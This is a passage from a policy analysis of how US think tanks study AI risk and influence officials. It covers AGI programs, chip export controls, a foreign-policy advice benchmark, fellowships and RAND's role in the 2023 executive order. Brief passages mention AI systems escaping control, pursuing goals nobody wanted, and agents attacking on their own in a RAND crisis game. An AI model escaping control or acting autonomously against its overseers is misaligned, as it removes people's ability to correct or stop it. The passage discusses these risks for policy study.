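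Egan and her colleagues present all this as a way to protect American leadership. They argue that a disaster could turn the public against AI, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear energy for decades. The comparison is reasonable, though high construction costs also held nuclear power back. Their argument gives even an administration that dislikes regulation a reason to prepare for a disaster.

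CNAS's discussion paper *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (May 2026) starts from the observation that commercial incentives will influence how AI develops and spreads, and that security interests include keeping AI reliable and controllable. The market will help keep AI controllable, leaving less for the government to do, if customers will pay more for an agent that stays within its instructions, but not if they mainly pay for speed.

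### Two earlier CNAS accounts of catastrophe

Bill Drexel's *Promethean Rivalry* (CNAS, 2025) considers what is at stake between the United States and China beyond economic and military power. He compares AI with nuclear weapons and space travel, which brought prestige and raised moral questions, and rates the prospects for cooperation in four fields.

| Field | US-Chinese influence over it | Potential for cooperation |
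|---|---|---|
| Norms of war, such as limits on autonomous weapons | Medium | Low |
| State power, such as surveillance and censorship | High | Negligible |
| Ethics of genetic engineering | High | Low |
| Catastrophic risks | Medium | Medium-low |

Drexel concludes that these problems require cooperation but that there won't be much of it. He argues that if China is uncooperative, near-equality between the two countries would probably start a race to the bottom on ethical standards, so the United States should seek "decisive technical superiority". He also thinks American talk of catastrophe is counterproductive abroad. Some developing countries suspect that safety rules will keep them from using AI fully, a suspicion Beijing has encouraged. He wants American diplomats to talk less about risks and more about what AI can do for people.

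Drexel's table gives catastrophic risk its best rating for cooperation, and RAND's Chase and Marcellino found some reason to cooperate on every danger in a similar set. Drexel nonetheless expects more from spreading American AI than from cooperation, because he considers China's weak safety culture the most likely source of a disaster. But a country trying to extend its lead as far as possible also has reasons to cut corners on safety. Katzke and Futerman would add that a bid for decisive superiority might provoke a war.

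Some of Drexel's reasoning about China comes from *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a CNAS primer he wrote with Caleb Withers. They thought AI catastrophes were especially likely to begin in China because the Communist Party is pushing AI development hard, has handled past crises badly and censors news of accidents.

The primer's more lasting contribution is its vocabulary. Officials often use "catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" interchangeably, but Drexel and Withers distinguish them by how well a state can cope. Local and regional responses are enough for emergencies and disasters. A catastrophe requires a response from the highest levels of government, and its effects are unmanageable at first. An existential event would overwhelm every state and end in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilization. Under these definitions, preparation can change an event's category. An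 epidemic that is a catastrophe for a country with poor disease surveillance might be only a disaster for one that catches it early.

Drexel and Withers then sort the sources of catastrophic risk under four questions.

| Dimension | Question for officials | An example |
|---|---|---|
| New capabilities | What could AI let people do? | Speed up the production of a biological weapon |
| Technical safety | How could the system fail? | It follows its instructions in a way nobody intended |
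| Use in complex systems | What happens when people rely on it? | An operator trusts a false automated warning |
| Conditions of development | What pressures are its makers under? | A company skimps on testing to beat a rival |

They expect catastrophes to come mostly from combinations of problems. For example, a military might buy a hastily tested warning system that mistakes a satellite launch for a missile, leaving an officer who has come to trust the system four minutes to decide how to respond. Better training for officers might prevent the disaster even if the software flaw remained.

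The June 2024 paper said that AI had not yet significantly changed any existing catastrophic risk, at least not obviously. Remler's finding about cyber operations two years later suggests that this assessment is out of date.

*Secure, Governable Chips*, part of CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*, examines whether mechanisms built into AI chips could help enforce rules on their use, much like the first layer of RAND's verification plan. In 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for CNAS that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range mainly shows how little of the smuggling the government could see, and chips that reported their location would narrow it.

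Chip controls don't stop a company from training a model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. Remler lists it among the ways China seeks an advantage. *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026), a September article from The Free Press that CNAS republished, argues that Chinese open-weight models are undermining American investment, partly through theft. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a collection of its experts' views from the same month, treats whether and how far to restrict China's access to chips as an open question.

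### CSIS tests the machine as an adviser

CSIS's best-known experiment on AI examines the danger that an official in a crisis might ask a language model what to do, which could happen without AGI. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested seven models that were prominent at the time. They worked in CSIS's Futures Lab with Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models. Experts wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, and the researchers recorded which course each model recommended. A later comparison of escalation drew on 66,473 data points, according to CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*.

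The models differed considerably. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* sorts them by whether they tended to raise or lower the intensity of a conflict.

| Tended to escalate | Tended to reduce the conflict |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
| Gemini 1.5 | GPT-4o |
| Qwen2 | Claude 3.5 |
| | Mixtral |

Two versions of Llama, made by the same company, ended up on opposite sides, so an agency can't judge a model by its maker. Replacing a large model with a smaller, cheaper one could unintentionally change the advice. CSIS attributes the differences to training data and later adjustments, which is a likely explanation, but the benchmark didn't test it.

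All eight models in the CSIS comparison also recommended more escalatory responses for the United States, Britain and France than for China and Russia. An American official and a Chinese official who consulted the same model about the same crisis might therefore get different advice only because of their nationality. *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark*, a 2026 version of the study by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, includes DeepSeek V3 as the eighth model. CSIS had earlier reported on DeepSeek separately in *Hawkish AI?*.

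These results show the models' preferences, but it is harder to say which preferences are wrong. Escalation is sometimes right, since a country that never escalates will struggle to deter others. The difference between countries is more troubling, although the models may have learned it from how those countries usually behave or how people write about them. All eight models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the scores are better evidence of the need for testing than of how current models behave.

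CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* similarly calls for routine testing and auditing of models before governments use them, with standards that public agencies and companies develop together. Scale AI would probably gain business from that, but an agency that skipped the tests would be relying on advice from a model it hadn't checked. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 already calls for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to compare how allies and adversaries adopt AI. CSIS's *AI Benchmarking and the Future of Foreign Policy* proposes that they also test how models handle escalation, diplomacy and economic pressure.

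CSIS also wants the American and Chinese presidents to discuss common benchmarks for AI in crises. Chase and Marcellino had this kind of cooperation in mind when they suggested keeping AI from accidentally escalating a crisis. The two governments could agree on the benchmark questions without showing each other their models, but neither would learn much about a secret system if the other simply reported that it had passed.

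CSIS's Wadhwani AI Center studies the supply of AI and the bodies that govern it. In October 2022, Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, explained how new American export controls aimed to cut off China's access to advanced AI chips, the software for designing them, the machines for making them, and the parts for those machines. Blocking only the chips would have encouraged China to make its own. In 2024, Allen and Georgia Adamson made recommendations for the international network of AI safety institutes shortly before it first met. These institutes are government bodies that test AI models and study their risks.

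Another CSIS analysis, *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, finds contradictory evidence on whether China is better than the United States at spreading AI through its economy, as many observers think, even if the United States builds the best models. In a 2024 survey, 83 percent of Chinese organizations said they used generative AI, compared with 65 percent of American ones, but the American organizations were slightly ahead in fully implementing it. A 2025 survey found use about equally widespread in Greater China and North America. The results depend on what each survey counts as adoption, and the figures don't measure how much users benefited.

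### Several Manhattan Projects

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) grew out of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. SCSP's *Cover Letter from the CEO* presents its work as a continuation of the commission's. It treats AGI as close and as a prize to win. SCSP's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a six-page memo to the president, forecast "the next level of AGI" for that year.

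The word "level" makes this prediction hard to check. It refers to a scale by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The chatbots of 2023 already counted as "emerging" AGI on that scale, and the next level was a system as good as a typical skilled adult at a wide range of mental tasks. AGI had not yet arrived under RAND's more demanding description.

SCSP saw the United States ahead of China in chips, data centers and private investment, with almost nine times as much private AI investment in 2023. China had more electricity, about 8,950 terawatt-hours in 2022 compared with 4,439 in the United States, and at least two national institutes that openly aimed to reach AGI. The US government had no named AGI program. SCSP wanted it to start several at once, because it reasoned that AGI depends on more than hardware and that a variety of attempts would improve the odds of success.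 One would be a computing cluster on a military base near the capital, led by a general. A steering committee would have six months to start the programs, and a national infrastructure bank would attract private capital for the long term.

The memo also calls for plans to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that an enemy turns against the United States. Two months later, Hendrycks, Schmidt (who founded SCSP) and Wang proposed a similar policy of deterrence by sabotage. They would threaten any bid to dominate AI, while SCSP would use such attacks against weaponized systems. SCSP also favored strict export controls, international cooperation on security, and protection for model weights.

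SCSP called its program affordable without giving a total cost. It also didn't discuss what would happen if an American AGI escaped control, a serious omission in a plan to build several quickly. SCSP claimed that China is better organized to adopt AI, but the surveys CSIS found on this were contradictory.

### Where they disagree

The table compares the four institutions by the danger that gets most attention in the work described here.

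| Institution | Main danger | Main request | AGI as a planning assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Surprise, from AI companies or from China | Better data and more transparency | Possible enough to watch for |
| CNAS | China, misuse or accident, depending on the analyst | A lead over China, more government testing, plans for incidents | Stipulated in one study, unnecessary in the others |
| CSIS | Biased AI advice in a crisis; Chinese access to advanced chips | Testing before official use; export controls | Not needed |
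| SCSP | Losing to China | Several national AGI programs | Expected soon |

None of the four treats loss of control as its main concern. CSET's workshop considered AI systems that pursue goals nobody wanted, CNAS lists it as one of its five mechanisms, and Drexel mentions it among the catastrophic risks. RAND has given loss of control much more prominence, devoting a crisis game to AI agents attacking on their own.

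Of the three think tanks, CNAS has the most open disagreement among its analysts. Drexel and Withers wrote *Catalyzing Crisis* together. The next year, Drexel argued that the American focus on catastrophic risk was helping China, while Withers, with Egan and Michaels, argued that American leadership depended on managing such risks. The two positions are partly compatible, since Drexel was mostly writing about what the United States tells other countries and Withers about what it does at home. Drexel also wanted quiet diplomacy on AI safety to continue. But they disagree about how much to expect from Beijing. Egan, Michaels and Withers would work even with adversaries on responding to AI incidents, while Drexel expects little from such talks.

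CNAS says it takes no institutional positions and that each publication reflects only its authors' views. If an official hears that "CNAS recommends" decisive superiority over China, the recommendation is therefore Drexel's, and the official could cite Remler, also from CNAS, against thinking in terms of a race.

At CSET, warnings about China's pursuit of AGI are in tension with doubts about what AGI would bring. If Lohn is right that winning guarantees nothing, a Chinese head start on some unfamiliar route to AGI would matter only if China could also turn the result into wealth or military power. The Peer Watch warning would still be useful, but as a reason to study how China uses AI as well as how it builds it.

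The institutions also interpret China's ambitions differently. Peer Watch describes an aggressive pursuit of AGI, and SCSP points to the two national institutes. *Superpowers and AGI* finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's, and might never do so. These accounts can all be true, because a large country can fund several AGI laboratories and still put most of its effort into factories and surveillance. But they would lead an official to different budgets. If AGI is one Chinese goal among many, a crash program in the United States might persuade Beijing to make it the main one.

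## How does their work reach officials?

Officials can encounter a think tank's argument without reading its report. They may hear it at a hearing or in a private meeting, or read it in a draft proposal or a memo from a colleague who used to work at the think tank. Since early 2025 the Pentagon has closed or narrowed several of these routes, but those through Congress and the largest research contracts have stayed open.

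### Hearings and closed meetings

Testimony is the most visible route. A congressional committee invites an expert, who submits a written statement and answers members' questions, and staff can quote the public record for years. Mitre presented his five problems to the Senate this way. In September 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, testified to a Senate subcommittee about existential risks from AI, especially biological ones, alongside Dewey Murdick, then CSET's director. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, 2023) quotes Senator Mitt Romney as saying that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Romney's wording suggests that he was already frightened, so the hearing may have strengthened his view rather than created it.

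Analysts who brief officials privately forgo publicity, but both sides can be more candid. The analyst can discuss unfinished work, and the official can admit that an agency has no plan. RAND says its AGI center's work for decisionmakers includes gaming and "convenings" as well as research.

Most closed meetings leave no public record. The Senate's AI Insight Forum of September 2023 is a partial exception, because reporters couldn't attend but knew who some of the participants were. Senators met there with technology executives and AI researchers, including Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, who thinks the attention to existential danger distracts Congress from harms that AI already causes. Later that month, several civil society groups with similar concerns held their own briefing on Capitol Hill, which Senator Cory Booker attended. Closed meetings don't necessarily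 exclude critics of the focus on existential danger, though these critics say they have less money and organization behind them.

### Draft proposals

A think tank researcher can also give congressional staff something close to a bill. Staff have little time and often little technical knowledge, so a workable draft helps them. Writing the first version also gives the researcher some control over what others debate.

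In April 2023, Alstott emailed a detailed plan to require licenses for work on advanced AI. He wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He also wrote that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it, and his name, off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email to Politico and said Alstott wanted the document kept private because it wasn't final, which is a normal reason to hold back a draft. Still, the public could not examine a proposal that a RAND researcher had shared with congressional staffers.

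By that autumn, licensing was part of a legislative framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. The timing is suggestive, but the senators could have got the idea from many people, including Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jason Matheny, RAND's president, who had both urged Congress to adopt licensing. Politico didn't produce a document connecting Alstott's draft to the framework. To show a connection, someone would need to find his provisions or wording in the senators' text, or a staffer willing to say where the text came from.

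### Studies that an agency orders

When an agency commissions a study, it poses the question, gives the researchers access to its data and pays for the work, so an official is already waiting for the result.

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which runs three FFRDCs, had an unusually strong position of this kind because its analysis supported a decision that the Pentagon couldn't skip. IDA supplied technical analysis to the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, and by law no weapon system can go into full production without that office's approval. Congress established the office in 1983 because lawmakers felt they knew too little about how well expensive weapons worked.

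The arrangement ended in May 2025, when Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, cut the office from 118 civilian employees to 30 and ended all its contractor support. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* reports that IDA then lost every task it had for the office, and that its president told staff the institute could not sustain its current size. Hegseth considered much of the office's work redundant and expected to save more than $300 million a year, from a budget of about $377 million.

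A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concluded that the reorganization had streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle. They also lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. The testing office has since restricted its annual reports to readers with a department access card, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). A defense official explained that adversaries could use AI to assemble profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That danger is plausible, but outside analysts without a card have also lost a source.

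The cuts were unrelated to AGI, but an FFRDC that built an AGI program around a single Pentagon office would run the same risk.

### Fellows in Congress and the agencies

A fellowship places an expert in a government office for a year or two, usually at another organization's expense. The office gets technical help it might not be able to afford, and the fellow can read drafts and attend meetings that are closed to outside analysts. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows in Congress and federal agencies.

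The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, runs the fellowship program that has drawn the most attention. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a grantmaker funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group of fellows.

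Three senators who led work on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Blumenthal's office had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows also worked in the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, on the House Science and Senate Commerce committees, and at RAND and CSET, which advise the government.

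Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular congressional offices. He said Horizon now operated independently of Open Philanthropy but didn't answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from the grantmaker. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said it had taken no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even while Horizon's founders were starting the program as Open Philanthropy consultants.

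An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 is only partly consistent with these replies. It invited candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but also said that the program valued ideological diversity and did not expect applicants to hold any particular worldview. Such a program could still attract mostly people who share its funder's concerns, even without testing their beliefs.

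The offices described very different roles. Senator Martin Heinrich's spokesperson said his fellow always worked under senior aides and that the senator made the decisions. Senator Todd Young's fellow had little to do with AI policy. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act, and the committee later hired that person full-time. Politico found fellows who appeared to be helping write AI bills but didn't trace any provision to one of them, so its headline about a network that "took over Washington" goes well beyond its evidence.

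Ethics specialists had a narrower objection. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests. A strict version of that rule would exclude many of the people who know most about AI, since most experts have such ties. A former chair of the congressional ethics office's board wanted disclosure, which would be easier to arrange. Zwetsloot himself said he hoped Congress and the agencies would one day have enough permanent experts to make such fellowships unnecessary.

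The program has grown since then. In a job advertisement in early 2026, the Horizon Institute for Public Service said it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was training and placing 35 more that year, its largest group yet. Placements have included the White House. For comparison, TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows for 2026, all in Congress. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) relays Horizon's call for its 2027 group, which offers placements of up to two years in agencies, Congress and think tanks. Horizon's figures are self-reported and don't show how many fellows work for the present administration.

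### Temporary government posts

The 1970 law also lets a university or think tank lend an employee to the government. Ben Buchanan moved from CSET to the Biden White House this way, according to paperwork a newspaper obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

Matheny, who had founded CSET, held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Matheny used the act to bring in Buchanan, who was running CSET's cybersecurity and AI project, to help with AI policy. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it monthly.

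Taxpayers therefore bore the cost, even though CSET at the time got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy. The nonprofit pays a Horizon fellow, so that arrangement raises different questions. The harder question in Buchanan's case is loyalty. Someone on loan can accept a short government post more easily because they have a job to go back to, but they may also expect to return to an employer whose reputation and funding depend partly on what the government does.

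Senator Ted Cruz complained to federal agencies in 2024 that AI experts hired under the act might be shaping policy to benefit their organizations' funders. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He pointed out that both Biden and Trump had used the act to hire AI experts. The documents show who hired and paid him, but not that CSET or its donors told him what to recommend. The Examiner acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them.

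### Careers that cross between them

Permanent job moves between these organizations and government are harder to recognize as a channel because nobody sends a report or gives a briefing. Analysts who become officials bring their worries with them and have former colleagues they can call. When officials move the other way, they know which decisions are coming up and what a busy reader needs to make them.

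Matheny has moved in both directions. He was working on HIV prevention in India when scientists announced that they had made the polio virus from scratch, and he began to worry about engineered diseases. According to RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022), he emailed Andrew Marshall, a former RAND researcher who directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. Marshall's reply introduced Matheny to national security. Matheny later joined the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, and became its director in 2015.

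Several other people in this field have similar histories.

| Person | In government | At a think tank |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | IARPA director; White House, 2021–2022 | Founded CSET; RAND's president since 2022 |
| Jim Mitre | Pentagon strategy posts; adviser to the deputy secretary on data and AI | Led RAND's Global and Emerging Risks; chief research officer since January 2026 |
| Jeff Alstott | IARPA; White House technology posts | Founded RAND's technology and security policy center |
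| Matan Chorev | State Department policy planning | RAND since March 2025; head of Global and Emerging Risks since March 2026 |
| Emma Borden | Pentagon policy office, 2021–2025 | Associate director of RAND's AGI center |

Mitre spent more than a decade at the Pentagon, where he was executive director of the 2018 National Defense Strategy. Between government jobs, he was chief strategy officer at Govini, a data analytics company. He now sets research priorities for RAND's US-based work (RAND, 2026). His Senate testimony on AGI makes practical requests for plans and experiments, which seems to reflect experience in turning broad worries into tasks for a department.

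These careers help explain why RAND took up AGI when its clients weren't asking for much work on it. Preventing technological disaster was already one of Matheny's priorities when he arrived in 2022. The careers also help explain why officials might respond when RAND contacts them, but they don't prove that the government adopted RAND's ideas. People often move to institutions that already share their views, so an official and a think tank may agree without either having persuaded the other.

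Overlapping careers can also make agreement look stronger than it is. Alstott worked with Matheny in the White House before both were at RAND, and Matheny had hired Buchanan from the center he founded. An official who heard the same warning from all three might count it as three independent opinions, although they had worked closely together. At IARPA, Matheny oversaw a large forecasting experiment and concluded that more diverse teams got better results. His conclusion is a good reason for officials to also consult people outside this circle.

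The moves also depend on elections. The Washington Times (2025) describes the usual pattern, in which outgoing officials take think tank jobs and many return to government after a later change of administration. Chorev and Borden both came to RAND after serving under Biden. They know how the State Department and the Pentagon work, but their closest contacts may have left government when they did.

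### How the Pentagon closed its doors

On March 13, 2025, Hegseth ordered the closing of the Office of Net Assessment, which gave Matheny his start, reassigned its staff and canceled related contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). Since 1973 the office had looked 20 to 30 years ahead, often with help from outside contractors. The New York Times (2025) reports that some of its studies reached only one or two readers, and that it favored risky research that others in the Pentagon were unlikely to attempt and that sometimes brought the military no tangible or immediate results. AGI is the sort of subject on which such an office could have sponsored research, because no current weapons program needs the results.

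A commentary from CNAS (2025) urged the Pentagon to reconsider, and Hegseth brought the office back that October with a smaller budget. The restoration seems to have been only partial, since the Department of Defense (2026) still placed Net Assessment among its former and disestablished positions in a June 2026 list of key officials.

The next restriction, in July 2025, applied to think tanks directly. The Pentagon withdrew senior officials from the Aspen Security Forum, a leading national security conference, and days later suspended participation in think tank and research events while its public affairs office vetted every invitation. *DOD reviews participation in all think-tank events* (Bertuca, 2025) quotes the chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying the department would not lend its name to events that "run counter to the values of this administration". Press secretary Kingsley Wilson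 went further, saying officials would no longer attend events by "America last" organizations, according to Military.com's *Pentagon Wants to Ban Officials from Participating in Forums Deemed Anti-Trump* (2025).

The Hill's *Pentagon halts participation in research, think tank events* describes the halt as applying "for now", and its scope was unclear at the time. An official who can't speak on a panel can still read a paper or take a phone call. But officials and analysts lose chance meetings, where analysts learn what worries officials and officials hear arguments that their staff would not have raised.

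Some organizations may have gained access. Axios' *The Pentagon's dramatic divorce from D.C. orthodoxy* (2025) describes the department turning from traditional forums to friendlier outlets such as Steve Bannon's "War Room." *The Pentagon’s Think Tank Ban Marks a Restructure, not a Severance*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, argues that the administration was redistributing access among think tanks. If so, a think tank's access may now depend more on its politics than on the quality of its research.

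ABC News' *US senator says Pentagon restrictions on Canada focus on think tanks* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a Republican senator said new Pentagon restrictions on Canada were largely about military officials' participation in think tank events and social engagements. This suggests that officials had not stopped attending such events for good.

### The end of many officer fellowships

Each year the military services also send some senior officers on fellowships to universities and think tanks instead of to a war college. The officers take what they learn about the researchers' subjects to their next commands, and the researchers get a colleague who knows how the military works.

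On February 27, 2026, Hegseth canceled 93 of these places at 22 institutions, starting with the 2026–27 academic year. The list attached to the Department of War's *Aligning Senior Service College Opportunities with American Values* (2026) includes four places at CSIS, two at CNAS and six at Georgetown University, which houses CSET. RAND is not on the list. Officers already enrolled could finish their year.

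The department named 21 possible replacements, all of them universities, colleges or government centers. Its criteria included having few relationships with adversaries and making "minimal public expressions in opposition of the Department". The second criterion could make institutions that hope to host officers more cautious about criticizing the Pentagon. *Statement by Chief Pentagon Spokesman, Sean Parnell* (2026) defended the cancellations as a way to get more rigorous education for taxpayers' money. Carrie Lee, a former professor of senior military education, told the news outlet NOTUS that the department was cutting itself off from a major source of research just as it was putting more emphasis on AI.

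CSIS and CNAS lost only a few places, but two officers a year comes to twenty over a decade, and some of them could have gone on to run the offices that buy or use AI.

### Which channels matter now

Contracts seem to be the most durable channel for defense research as a whole. RAND's National Defense Research Institute won its large task order a year after the freeze on events, so the Pentagon evidently still wants RAND's analysis, though not necessarily its views on AGI. The contracts also give RAND's analysts more regular contact with defense officials than CNAS and CSIS have.

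Even this channel is not entirely secure. Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* (2026) describes a proposed review of whether military laboratories, FFRDCs and university research centers duplicate or compete with private industry. The Pentagon's principal adviser on science and technology told DefenseScoop that a review had identified almost 90 bodies. Officials who favor commercial suppliers could use such a review to cut study centers, although private firms have little reason to pay for research that no customer would buy.

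On AGI in particular, Congress is probably the most dependable audience, because the Pentagon can't stop a committee from inviting a RAND witness or a senator from accepting a Horizon fellow. It may matter more when think tank staff move into the executive branch, because they are then present when officials make decisions. But the best-documented cases date from the Biden years, and there is much less public evidence about who advises the present administration on AGI.

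Some channels also leave better records than others. Hearings produce transcripts, contracts produce award notices, and staff loans produce invoices that reporters can request. But the Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to Congress, so the public learned about Alstott's 40 staffers only because Politico obtained an email.

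## Did think tanks shape the 2023 executive order and the chip export controls?

Four kinds of evidence can support a claim that a think tank shaped a policy. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. The think tank proposed the idea before the government adopted it.
2. The official text matches the proposal.
3. People who took part in the decision say the think tank's work mattered.
4. Documents show officials using the work, as when wording from a think tank's draft reappears in the final rule.

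A policy's resemblance to a think tank's earlier proposal is weak evidence, by itself, that the think tank influenced it. Several groups have usually proposed the obvious remedies before a problem reaches the White House. Think tanks also recommend so many things that some are bound to happen. Matheny (2023), in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, gave a Senate committee eight recommendations at one hearing. One was to spend more on biosecurity, so almost any later increase in that budget would match it.

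Government plans can also influence what think tanks recommend. Analysts who used to work in government often hear what their former colleagues are planning, and they may recommend a measure that officials are already preparing.

A match between a think tank's proposal and government policy is stronger evidence of influence when it is specific. Many people could decide independently that the government should know about the most powerful AI models, but fewer would choose the same numerical threshold to define them.

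By these standards, RAND clearly contributed to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, although it is hard to tell how much. The best evidence that think tanks influenced the chip controls is that several people moved from CSET into the White House. There is much less evidence that a think tank's paper changed the rules.

### What the executive order required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The dispute over RAND mostly concerns section 4, which set reporting requirements for companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models capable enough to endanger national security. These companies had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and how the models performed in red-team tests (Federal Register, 2023). Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report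 its location and computing power.

Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the order applied the duty to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. The threshold for a cluster was 10^20 operations per second. Running at full speed, a cluster of that size would reach the 10^26 training threshold in a million seconds, or about 12 days.

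Before training a model, a company can estimate how much computing power it will use, but it can't be sure what the model will be able to do. That makes computing power a convenient trigger for early reporting, but a crude one, because better algorithms produce more capable models with the same amount of computing.

Six weeks before Biden signed the order, RAND's Jeff Alstott proposed the same threshold, 10^26 operations, in his Senate testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023). He described this as several times more than any existing AI system had used, so a rule at that level would have applied only to future models. All three witnesses at the hearing came from think tanks: RAND, CSET and CSIS (U.S. Senate, 2023).

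| Alstott's proposal | What section 4 of the order did |
|---|---|
| Make owners report clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips, secure them and check who uses them for very large jobs | Required reports on clusters above 10^20 operations per second; told Commerce to propose rules on foreign customers of American cloud companies |
| Require developers to secure models above 10^26 operations against theft | Required developers to report their security measures, at the same threshold |
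| Have independent assessors review these models, with the option of holding back unsafe ones | Required developers to report the results of red-team tests |
| Create a safe harbor where companies and government can share safety problems | No counterpart in the reporting rules |
| Make gene-synthesis companies check who their customers are | Ordered a framework to encourage screening, including of customers |
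| Require screening of synthetic genetic material above a set length | Covered by the same framework, with criteria for dangerous sequences |

Senator Ted Cruz emphasized this resemblance in a September 2024 letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), where Cruz was the senior Republican. He wrote that the order "captures all six" recommendations. This is an overstatement, because Alstott wanted outside reviews that could stop a release, while the order mostly involved collecting information from companies. The cluster thresholds also differ. The order's threshold equals roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100s, ten times Alstott's figure, since the H100, a leading chip at the time, performs about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic commonly used for training.

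Still, the order and the testimony share an exact training threshold, a reporting duty for clusters, and an unusual pairing of AI rules with gene-synthesis rules. The three together are unlikely to be a coincidence. But six weeks is a short time to write a sweeping executive order, so the testimony probably didn't cause the match. More likely, Alstott told the senators what RAND had already told the White House, or the order and the testimony both drew on ideas then circulating among the same experts.

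### RAND's part in the drafting

Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had helped write the order. According to Cruz's letter, the report said that a senior information scientist at RAND (Alstott's title) and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), published within a day or so of the Politico report, says RAND drafted "the final documents", a stronger claim than Cruz made.

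RAND did not deny taking part. According to Cruz, a spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday said that RAND exists to do research and share it with policymakers. In 2025 RAND told Fox News, for *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order but that RAND researchers had provided technical expertise and analysis at policymakers' request. Cruz says that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help with the drafting days before Biden signed the order. These statements are compatible if Matheny was describing his colleagues' work.

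Participants confirmed that RAND contributed, even though they were facing criticism and had reason to play it down. The dispute is over who had the ideas. An AI researcher told Politico, in a remark repeated by the conservative site Liberty Nation, that RAND had been the "initial recommender" of key provisions when it should have been helping the administration carry out its own priorities. The researcher called this an "influence operation". RAND says it was responding to requests from officials.

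Both accounts could be partly right if the administration set the aim and RAND supplied much of the design. For example, an official might have asked how the government could learn about a dangerous model before its release, and a researcher might have proposed a reporting requirement with a numerical threshold.

The administration had sources other than RAND for the order's aims. In July 2023 seven leading AI companies had promised the White House that they would test their models before release and protect the weights. Sam Altman had already asked Congress for AI licensing. The order's gene-synthesis framework was to build on existing government guidance, so that idea was not new either. Without RAND, Biden would probably still have signed an order that included some kind of safety testing. It is less clear whether it would have set the same computing threshold or required companies to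 report large computing clusters.

Comparing RAND's drafts with the signed text would help show whether RAND shaped the order, but no such comparison appears to be public. Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in detail and to name everyone who had worked on the order. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) reports that the House science committee had by then raised concerns about research from groups like RAND in a letter to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which the order put in charge of developing AI tests.

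### What outlived the order

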